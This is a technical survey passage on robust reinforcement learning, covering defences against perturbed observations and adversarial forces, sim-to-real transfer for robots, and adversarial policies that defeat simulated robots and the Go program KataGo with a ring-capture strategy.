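**RADIAL** (2021) trains the agent against a worst case that depends on whether each action is good or bad. In PPO, an action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and limits how much the policy can gain from a single update. RADIAL computes the same loss, but uses the lowest probability an attacker could cause for actions with a positive advantage and the highest for actions with a negative one.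 For example, suppose an action has a probability of 0.5, but an attacker could move it anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If its advantage is 2, RADIAL counts it as $0.3/0.5 \times 2 = 1.2$. If its advantage is −2, RADIAL counts it as $0.7/0.5 \times (-2) = -2.8$. The agent can reduce the loss by narrowing the range of probabilities an attacker can cause in states where the choice of action affects the return.

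**WocaR-RL**, from Liang and colleagues' paper, also looks further ahead. It trains a second critic to predict the return under continued attack, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', a')$$

The set $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions an attacker could make the agent take in the next state. Convex relaxation gives a slightly larger set, so the target is conservative. The policy then favours actions with high $Q_{\text{wc}}$ as well as high ordinary value, which would steer the agent away from the bomb. The critic can learn from stored transitions, so the method needs no attacker and no extra experience. The full method also includes SA-Reg's penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the best and worst actions have very different values.

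Liang and colleagues compared SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL on Atari games with a perturbation budget of 3/255. In BankHeist, the learned attack PA-AD cut a standard DQN's score from 1,308 to 102. Under the same attack, the SA-Reg agent scored 489, the RADIAL agent 508 and the WocaR-RL agent 754. Without an attack, their scores were only 5 to 10% below the standard agent's. The SA-Reg and RADIAL agents each scored 1,176 against PGD, which doesn't plan ahead, so an agent can resist attacks on single decisions and still be vulnerable to an attacker that plans.

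### One bound behind the penalties

In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, related all three penalties to the gap between an agent's nominal return $J(\pi)$ and its worst-case return $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$. For SA-Reg they proved that

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

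$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the attack. This bound corrects the 2020 bound, whose proof omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. It also replaces the largest divergence in any state with the average over the states the agent visits, and SA-Reg reduces this average in practice.

The correction raises the constant only slightly, from 19,802 to 20,000 when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. An average divergence of 1% still allows a gap of 200, the largest possible. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 would require an average divergence of 0.05% or less.

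The bound is still useful for guiding training because the gap goes to zero as the divergence does, and a training algorithm can estimate the divergence from ordinary episodes and reduce it by gradient descent. But the bound can't be used to predict how much return a particular agent will lose.

For RADIAL, the bound has two parts:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi,\; a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \alpha^A\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

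The first part is RADIAL's penalty, which estimates the loss from the bad actions the attack causes as if the agent still visited the same states. The second part is SA-Reg's penalty with a different constant, $\alpha^A$, and it covers the further loss that can occur because those actions lead to new states. This is a good reason to use both penalties together.

The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL shows why SA-Reg's penalty helps, but not what WocaR-RL's own term contributes. Its first part, $-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{wc}}]$, equals the negative of the gap, by a standard identity that Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs. The gap is therefore at most its own negative plus twice SA-Reg's bound, which rearranges to SA-Reg's bound.

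### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Designers usually find a good value of $\lambda$ by trial and error and keep it fixed throughout training. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the gap and let the algorithm adjust the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,[C(\pi) - \Delta_{\max}]\big)$$

$C(\pi)$ is the estimated upper bound on the gap, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap the designer will accept, as a share of the agent's current return, and $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises when the estimate exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. The approach is called RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the two bounds above, while RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

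Agents were trained with eight methods on three MuJoCo tasks, and each agent was tested against 2,328 attackers that differed in their settings or random seed: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. The table shows the return without an attack, then the lowest result across the three types of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
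| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

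Adding SA-Reg's penalty raised the worst-case return of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task, often by thousands. WocaR-RL's collapse from 5,666 to −89 on HalfCheetah shows that its worst-case critic gave little protection by itself. That result comes from a version without the weighted penalty that Liang and colleagues had included, so it doesn't reflect the full method.

One RaC method had the highest worst-case return on HalfCheetah, and another had the highest on the other two tasks. RaC-SA lost less than 4% of its return on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over easily, every method lost at least 43%.

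The scores also vary widely between episodes. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, RaC-Radial averaged 4,849 on Walker2d with a standard deviation of 2,002. Each average covers only the middle half of 1,000 episodes, so it leaves out the worst quarter, which matters for a robot that must not fall.

Andam and colleagues' results are probably somewhat better than a newly trained agent would achieve, because of how they selected the agents. They trained agents with many settings, kept those with high nominal returns, and discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They then ran the full set of attacks on the remaining agents and reported the one that did best.

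The self-adjusting weight also didn't remove the need for tuning, since the designer now has to choose the limit $\Delta_{\max}$. Under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial had a return of only 888 on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10%, but 4,680 with 20%. Judging by their scores, the RaC-SA agents in the table had a limit of 50% on HalfCheetah, where the agent lost 4%, and 20% on Hopper, where it lost 53%.

The limit is therefore a poor guide to the actual loss. One reason is that the practical algorithm omits some terms of the bound and replaces the largest possible reward with the largest seen in recent episodes. An agent that satisfies the estimated constraint may not satisfy the true one.

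### Estimating attacked returns from ordinary episodes

Andam and colleagues' other method from September 2026, Advis, estimates the worst-case return without an attacker or a second critic. It uses importance sampling, a way to estimate how one policy would do from episodes that another policy played. Each episode's return gets the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the policy that generated the episode assigned to its action at step $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability that the current policy would assign to the same action under the worst-case attack. If an attack would make an episode's actions half as likely, the episode counts half as much. Because the weights multiply across steps, the estimate includes the accumulated effect of an attack, which SA-Reg and RADIAL do not account for.

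Multiplying so many ratios also makes the estimate unstable. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the episode adds almost nothing to the average. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode, normalises the weights in some versions, and increases the perturbation budget gradually during training. The worst-case probabilities come from RADIAL's formula, which finds the worst case for each action separately, so they generally don't add up to 1. This makes the estimate approximate even with unlimited data.

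Advis had the best worst-case return of six methods on all three tasks, with 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. But Andam and colleagues tested each method without SA-Reg's added penalty. RADIAL with SA-Reg, from the table above, did better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d against the same number of attackers. Whether Advis or SA-Reg is better on Walker2d also depends on how much weight the designer gives to the very worst attacks. Advis had the higher average return over the worst 1 or 2% of attackers, while SA-Reg did better over larger shares, up to 10%, the largest examined.

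### Allowing for a false observation

An agent that knows its observations may be false can treat each one as a clue to the true state, which must lie within $\epsilon$ of it. Belaire and colleagues build this into training. For an observation $s_o$, their method assigns a probability $b(s)$ to nearby states and computes

$$\delta(s_o) = R(s_o,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[R(s,a)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s'_o)]$$

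This quantity, a practical form of adversarial counterfactual error, adds up the reward the agent would lose by acting on $s_o$ if it were actually in each of the nearby states. Training subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ from the advantage, so the agent gives up some reward to avoid situations where a false observation would cause a large loss.

The probabilities depend on what an attacker would gain. In the version called A3B, a nearby state gets a high probability if showing the agent $s_o$ there would change its action almost as much as the best available attack. The state gets a low probability if another available attack would change the action much more.

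Under the PA-AD attack, A3B's returns were 4,478 on HalfCheetah and 4,931 on Walker2d, compared with 4,148 and 3,895 for WocaR-RL. Another method, Protected, did better than A3B on three of four robots, but it chooses among several policies based on their performance over as many as 800 attacked episodes. This would be unsafe for a self-driving car, because failures during those episodes could be crashes.

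These attacks were less thorough than the 2026 attacks. Belaire and colleagues trained each attacker for 500 episodes and used the same training for every agent. Andam and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it hadn't converged after 2 million steps, so they have no result for it against their larger set of attackers.

### Off-policy training

Off-policy algorithms need less experience than PPO, but they are hard to combine with alternating training because the attacker has to learn from episodes against a fixed agent. An off-policy agent changes constantly as it learns from its replay buffer, so the attacker's experience is soon out of date.

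Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by deriving the attacker from the agent's own critic. Since the attacker's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, so is its value function, and there is no need to learn it separately. One version of their method, VALT-SOFT, chooses false observations with probability

$$\nu(\hat{s}|s) \propto p(\hat{s}|s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\big)$$

$V(s,\hat{s})$ is the value of acting on $\hat{s}$ when the true state is $s$, and a small $\alpha$ concentrates the attack on the most harmful observations. The distribution $p$ describes which perturbations are plausible. Here it is uniform within the budget. The earlier paper *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) explains that $p$ could also describe sensor noise with no fixed limit. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes uniform noise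 with the most harmful observation a gradient search can find.

They tested both versions with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. The table shows the return without an attack and then the lowest return under any attack. "SAC + SA-Reg" is SAC with SA-Reg's penalty.

| Robot | SAC | SAC + SA-Reg | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 5,881 → 3,584 |
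| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 3,228 → 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

The VALT methods helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Walker2d the simple SA-Reg penalty gave the best worst-case return. On Hopper, plain SAC kept a return of 2,979 without a defence, while the best PPO agent with a defence kept 1,806 in the same tests. For this robot, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the choice of defence.

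### The price in nominal return

Robust agents often have a lower nominal return, meaning their return when no one attacks them. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had a nominal return 45% below plain SAC's, and its average return is higher only if full-strength attacks occur in more than about 51% of episodes. On Walker2d, SA-Reg's penalty lowered SAC's nominal return by only 26 points, less than the normal variation between episodes, and the penalised agent has the higher average return once attacks occur in about one episode in 200.

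A small gain in return under attack can come with a much larger loss when there is no attack. Among PPO agents on Hopper, RaC-Radial had the best worst-case return of the eight methods Andam and colleagues compared, 358 points above SA-Reg's, but its nominal return was 938 points lower. It would earn more than the SA-Reg agent on average only if strong attacks occurred in more than 72% of episodes.

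## Does training against disturbing forces prepare an agent for different physics?

A robot trained in a simulator may fail on a real floor, even with perfectly accurate sensors, because the floor is more slippery, the load heavier or the motors slower than in training. Engineers usually prepare for this with domain randomization, which draws new values for friction, mass and other physical properties at the start of each training episode. They have to decide which properties to vary, and how widely.

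Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), proposed an alternative that doesn't need such a list. They trained a second policy to push the robot's body in the simulator. They argued that errors in the simulated physics act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot moves as if something were pushing back at its feet. An agent that has learned to withstand all such forces should cope with the real floor.

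### Treating wrong physics as a push

A simple case shows what this requires. Suppose a motor pushes a cart of mass $m$ along a level track with force $u$, but the real cart has mass $km$. An adversary in the simulator can reproduce the real cart's motion by adding a force $w$ such that

$$\frac{u+w}{m} = \frac{u}{km}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = -\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)u$$

To imitate a cart twice as heavy, the adversary must push against the motor with half the motor's force at every moment. If the adversary can use only a tenth of the motor's full force, it can imitate a cart at most about 11% heavier when the motor runs at full power.

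The adversary's pushes also need not resemble the effect of a heavier cart, since it is trained to lower the return as much as possible. If training solved the max-min problem exactly and the adversary were strong enough to imitate a heavier cart, the return with that cart would still be at least the worst-case return. But the worst-case return may be low, and training only approximates the solution.

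Like ATLA in the previous section, RARL trains the agent and the adversary in turn, holding one fixed while it updates the other. It repeats this for 100 rounds on a simple pendulum and 500 on harder tasks.

Pinto and colleagues had the adversary push the foot on Hopper, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. They trained 50 agents per task with standard mass and friction, then changed both. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL agents had higher returns than ordinary agents for most combinations of mass and friction. With standard mass and friction, the best RARL agent scored higher than the best ordinary agent on HalfCheetah (5,444 versus 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 versus 5,418), and less than 2% lower on Hopper and Swimmer.

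All of these tests took place in simulation, and later work made the results look less impressive. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) reports that standard reinforcement learning already coped with the changes in mass and friction used in earlier work, so it tested much larger changes.

### How the game goes wrong

An agent may learn to cancel one adversary's pushes without becoming more robust in general. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies a crosswind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. In their experiments, agents trained against a single adversary did far worse against adversaries from other training runs than against their own.

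Training can also stall. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, demonstrate this with a tiny game in which the agent chooses $\theta$ to raise the score and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to lower it:

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

At the equilibrium, $\theta$, $\omega$ and the score are all 0. But if $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5, gradient training ends on the curve $\theta\omega = 0.5$, where the score is −0.25, the lowest possible. The agent could improve its score by changing $\theta$ in either direction, but it stays there because the gradient is zero.

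A third problem, also seen with altered observations, is that an adversary that is too strong can stop the agent from learning the task at all.

### More opponents, or gentler ones

Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent against several adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. The adversaries altered the motor commands by up to 25% of full power instead of pushing the body. The table shows average returns on eight tests in which some body parts had high friction and others low friction. The domain-randomization agents had trained on the same range of friction values, but not on these combinations.

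| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries clearly helped on Hopper and HalfCheetah but made almost no difference on Ant. Larger populations were not always better, perhaps because each adversary got less training. Training against a population also does not guarantee good worst-case performance. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained against a population balanced a pendulum during training but failed against a newly trained adversary.

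Kamalaruban and colleagues address this problem by adding random noise to every update of both policies and averaging the results. This approximates a mixed equilibrium, in which each side picks its policy at random, as a good rock-paper-scissors player picks each move. In the tiny game, the noise moves the players off the curve where gradient training stalls and, on average, towards the equilibrium.

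Another approach is to start with an easy adversary. QARL, from Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, lets the adversary push at full strength from the start but makes its choices nearly random at first. It picks a push $w$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(w|s) \propto \exp\!\big(-Q(s,w)/\alpha\big)$$

where $Q(s,w)$ is the agent's expected return after that push. A large $\alpha$ makes all pushes about equally likely, and a small one concentrates on the most harmful. The algorithm lowers $\alpha$ as long as the agent's return stays above a set threshold.

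Reddi and colleagues compared these methods on 15 simulated tasks. The table shows the change in score relative to SAC agents trained without an adversary. The middle column covers episodes with a new adversary, trained after the agent's own training had ended. The last column covers episodes with no adversary but with changes to physical properties such as mass and friction.

| Method | New adversary | Changed physics |
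|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Noisy updates (MixedNE-LD) | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Preset increase in adversary strength (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic increase in maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Reddi and colleagues blame the other methods' losses on forces so strong that they hindered learning. But limiting the force early in training didn't solve the problem, while QARL's full-strength, nearly random pushes did. Random pushes may help because they expose the agent to many kinds of disturbance before the adversary settles on a few. In a maze with a strong crosswind, the QARL agent learned to anchor one leg to the ground, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. The RARL agent never learned to reach the goal.

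### RACER

RACER, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, introduced in September 2026, builds on QARL with two changes. One gives the adversary a reason to ease off when the robot is already in trouble. The adversary's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r + R(s)\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i \max(0,\, \epsilon_i - s_i)$$

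Here $r$ is the agent's reward, $s_i$ is a quantity such as torso height, $\epsilon_i$ is its safe minimum and $\beta_i$ is a weight. For quantities that should stay low, the difference is reversed. If the safe height is 1 metre, the robot has sunk to 0.6 and the weight is 1, the adversary loses 0.4. On the task Walker-Run, this penalty produced higher and steadier returns than having the adversary ignore the risk or attack harder at risky moments.

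The other change concerns the critics. SAC trains two and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Under attack the two can drift far apart, and the lower one may then be much too pessimistic. RACER therefore adds a penalty for disagreement, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

$S$ is the average size of the estimates and $\delta$ is a small constant. If $S$ were 80, estimates of 100 and 60 would add a penalty of 5. Wu and colleagues divide by $S$ so that one weight suits tasks with different reward scales. This only partly works, because if all rewards were ten times larger, the penalty would grow tenfold but the ordinary critic loss would grow a hundredfold.

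The experiments compared RACER with SAC, RARL, MixedNE-LD, CAT and QARL on four tasks, with five training runs each. Against newly trained adversaries, RACER averaged 300 on Walker-Run, 190 on Hopper-Stand and 310 on Cheetah-Run. The best of the other adversarially trained agents scored 258, 153 and 293. On Cartpole-Balance, RACER, QARL and RARL all scored about 498. RACER's lead is small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper-Stand, it led by 37 points, with a standard deviation of 191.

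The tests with changed physics are also hard to interpret. On Walker-Run, QARL averaged 214. Adding a critic penalty raised the average to 264 at a weight of 0.0001, but gave 205 at 0.001 and 216 at 0.01. At 0.001, the agents did worse than QARL on all four tasks. This uneven pattern suggests that luck in the training runs explains part of the improvement, so more runs are needed to confirm RACER's advantage over QARL.

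### Pushes compared with random physics

Domain randomization maximises the average return over the physics it samples, so an agent may do well in some conditions at the expense of others. In Vinitsky and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, an agent trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the standard value specialised in slippery floors and did badly elsewhere. When they changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization gave the most robust agent. An adversary can help when an agent specialises like this, because it seeks out the conditions the agent has neglected.

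*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the most direct test of whether training against disturbing forces prepares an agent for changed mass. Lee and Lee trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, then measured the cost (lower is better) under a steady sideways force and with changed masses. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

| Training | Standard conditions | Strongest force | Worst masses |
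|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization of mass | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Regulated adversary (CoDRA) | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomization, whose training had included changed masses, performed best when the masses changed and worst under a strong force. RARL performed best under force, though hardly better than ordinary training, and slightly worse than ordinary training when the masses changed. On this task, an agent's performance under force was a poor predictor of its performance with a different cart or pole.

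In CoDRA, Lee and Lee's method, the adversary tries to raise the ratio of the agent's cost to the squared size of the adversary's pushes. Doubling a push quadruples its squared size, so this helps the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples.

Training with CoDRA helped much more on a harder task with two linked poles, where a fall ends the episode. Under a force of 4, which is within the range used in training, CoDRA agents fell in 8% of episodes, while agents trained with the main alternatives fell in 54–100%. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses, although its adversary never changed the masses during training. For the ninth, a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method. Agents trained with random pushes also coped with changed masses. Their average cost over all nine combinations was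 1.28, compared with 0.89 for CoDRA, a difference within the variation between runs.

Learned adversaries seem most useful when a mistake is hard to recover from and the designer can't list in advance what might change. If the designer knows that the load will vary, varying the load in training is more reliable.

### Attacks on actions, and several disturbances at once

An adversary that alters motor commands is easier to set up than one that pushes the body, because the designer doesn't have to choose where the forces act. However, Kamalaruban and colleagues note that training against altered commands covers only the changes in physics that a different action could reproduce. For example, a robot's motors may not be able to reproduce the effect of a gust that lifts it off the ground.

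The training can also make an agent worse at its ordinary task. Lee and Lee tested two versions on the single pole. In the first, the adversary replaced the agent's action 10% of the time, and in the second, it contributed 10% of every action. Under standard conditions, the cost rose from 0.61 for the ordinary agent to 4.24 and 8.17, respectively. Both agents also did worse than the ordinary one under the strongest force.

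Training an agent separately against altered observations, covered in the previous section, and against pushes doesn't guarantee that it can handle both at once. A robot that uses its tilt sensor to recover from a push can't do so if an attacker alters the reading at the same moment. Roboticists often train with several random disturbances together. In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026), the training included sensor noise, delays and random forces, and the resulting policy let a real four-legged robot open doors and crawl through tight spaces. Such training helps prepare a robot for ordinary faults, but random disturbances rarely coincide in the most harmful way.

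### Tests on real robots

Domain randomization has long been used on physical robots. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) cites a drone that flew in 2017 after training in randomized simulations, and a robot hand that handled a Rubik's Cube in 2019 after training with randomization ranges that widened as it improved. But randomization alone wasn't enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. Engineers first had to model its motors more accurately, then randomize only what remained uncertain.

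Designers still choose the ranges largely by trial and error, and they may discover an omission only when the real robot fails. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid had learned to walk with stiff ankles. This worked in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unusual angle, so the team added rough ground to the training. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies trained with very wide ranges as robust but inefficient.

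Randomization isn't always necessary. In one real-world test in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a policy trained without it also performed well.

Learned adversaries have also been used with real robots. *LiRA* (2024) used one to apply virtual forces to a four-legged robot and faced the familiar problem of how strong to make them, since weak forces taught the robot nothing and the strongest easily toppled it. *HAFO* (2025) combined adversarial training of a humanoid's upper body with gradually increasing forces. The controller withstood stronger pushes in most directions than a version without the force training, and a real G1 humanoid completed several tasks involving external forces. These hardware demonstrations don't isolate the adversary's contribution, so they can't show that a learned adversary prepares a robot better than random forces would.

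The kind of disturbance also matters. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), training a humanoid without forces on its hands lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points against pushes on the hands and by 26 points against pushes while it crouched, but raised it by 4 points under a sustained load. A new payload is more like a sustained load than a sudden push, so training with pushes may do little to prepare a robot for it.

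Some recent systems adjust to new physics during use instead of relying on training to cover it. *PACE* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that estimates the disturbance acting on it every 0.003 seconds and compensates. Its policy had trained only on flat ground, but the robot kept its balance over steps and other difficult terrain. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt a learned model of a two-legged robot's dynamics to the conditions the robot meets. The robot handled a payload of 80% of its own weight and an oily floor.

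## How can a weak opponent beat a superhuman agent?

An opponent's moves in a game determine much of what an agent sees, even though the opponent can't tamper with the agent's sensors or push it with virtual forces. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that this influence is enough to make some well-trained agents fail, even when the opponent barely plays the game.

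### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues used four games between simulated robots: a penalty shootout, a contest between a runner and a blocker, and sumo wrestling with either humanoids or four-legged robots. The victims were agents that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and used PPO to train an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. Because the victim was frozen, the adversary could treat it as part of the environment, as with the learned attacks on observations. The adversary had no access to the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each game.

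In the runner's game, the usual blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

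Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the adversary caused the runner's falls. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| Opponent | Runner sees its opponent | Runner sees a fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% or less |

The runner did worse when an ordinary blocker was hidden from it, but became almost unbeatable when the adversary was hidden. This shows that the adversary was winning through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

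The adversary apparently won by finding particular unfamiliar positions that made the victim act badly, since strange behaviour alone was usually not enough. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won 30–50% of penalty shootouts, but less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity that ordinary opponents produced in the victims' policy networks. The adversary produced the least likely activity under this model, but random opponents produced activity almost as unlikely and still usually lost.

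The attack worked much less well in four-legged sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer inputs, 15 joint positions compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first one had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training may have fixed the original confusion but left the runner open to a different attack.

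### Training an opponent for KataGo

These robots were not superhuman, so stronger agents might not have the same problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo's network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, KataGo uses both outputs to search through possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

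$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate of the positions examined after that move, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for the move, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after it, and $N$ is the number examined from the current position. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. The search therefore concentrates on moves with high value estimates or high network probabilities, and returns to neglected moves only occasionally.

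The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

The adversary trained against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo. Its network started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played an early KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Later opponents also searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

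The adversary's search also had to change. A self-play program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does, which is wrong when the opponent is a different program. The adversary instead looked ahead as follows:

1. At its own turn, it picked a promising move with its own network and a version of the formula above.
2. At KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network on the position and drew a reply from the resulting probabilities.
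3. When it reached a new position, it estimated the value with its own network and updated the averages along the path.

The method requires a copy of KataGo to query, but not its weights. It predicts how KataGo would reply without searching, so it underestimates an opponent that searches. A more accurate version also simulates KataGo's search, but this multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits.

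The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules counted stray stones that human players would have agreed to remove. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo trained and played under these rules, in response to observers who thought it had lost only on a technicality. They then programmed KataGo not to pass early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the adversary's training against this patched version produced a completely different strategy.

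### The ring attack, move by move

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes it off the board. The player with more stones and surrounded points at the end wins.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits:

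- Moves 1 to 9: White plays poor moves, and KataGo soon puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
- Move 20: White starts a small group of four stones that a good player would consider lost. Elsewhere White stays near the edges, leaving the centre to Black. Black's stones gradually form a ring around the small group.
- Move 74: White begins to surround the ring from the outside, which takes more than 100 moves. Black could still save the ring, and with it the game, by a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find.
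- Move 189: White closes the last way out. Black plays on for another 109 moves but can't recover.

In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The strategy is risky for the adversary, which gives up most of the board to set up the capture. In ten sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won eight by 48 to 134 points and lost the other two by 156 and 232.

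The table shows the adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. The adversary itself examined only 600 positions per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

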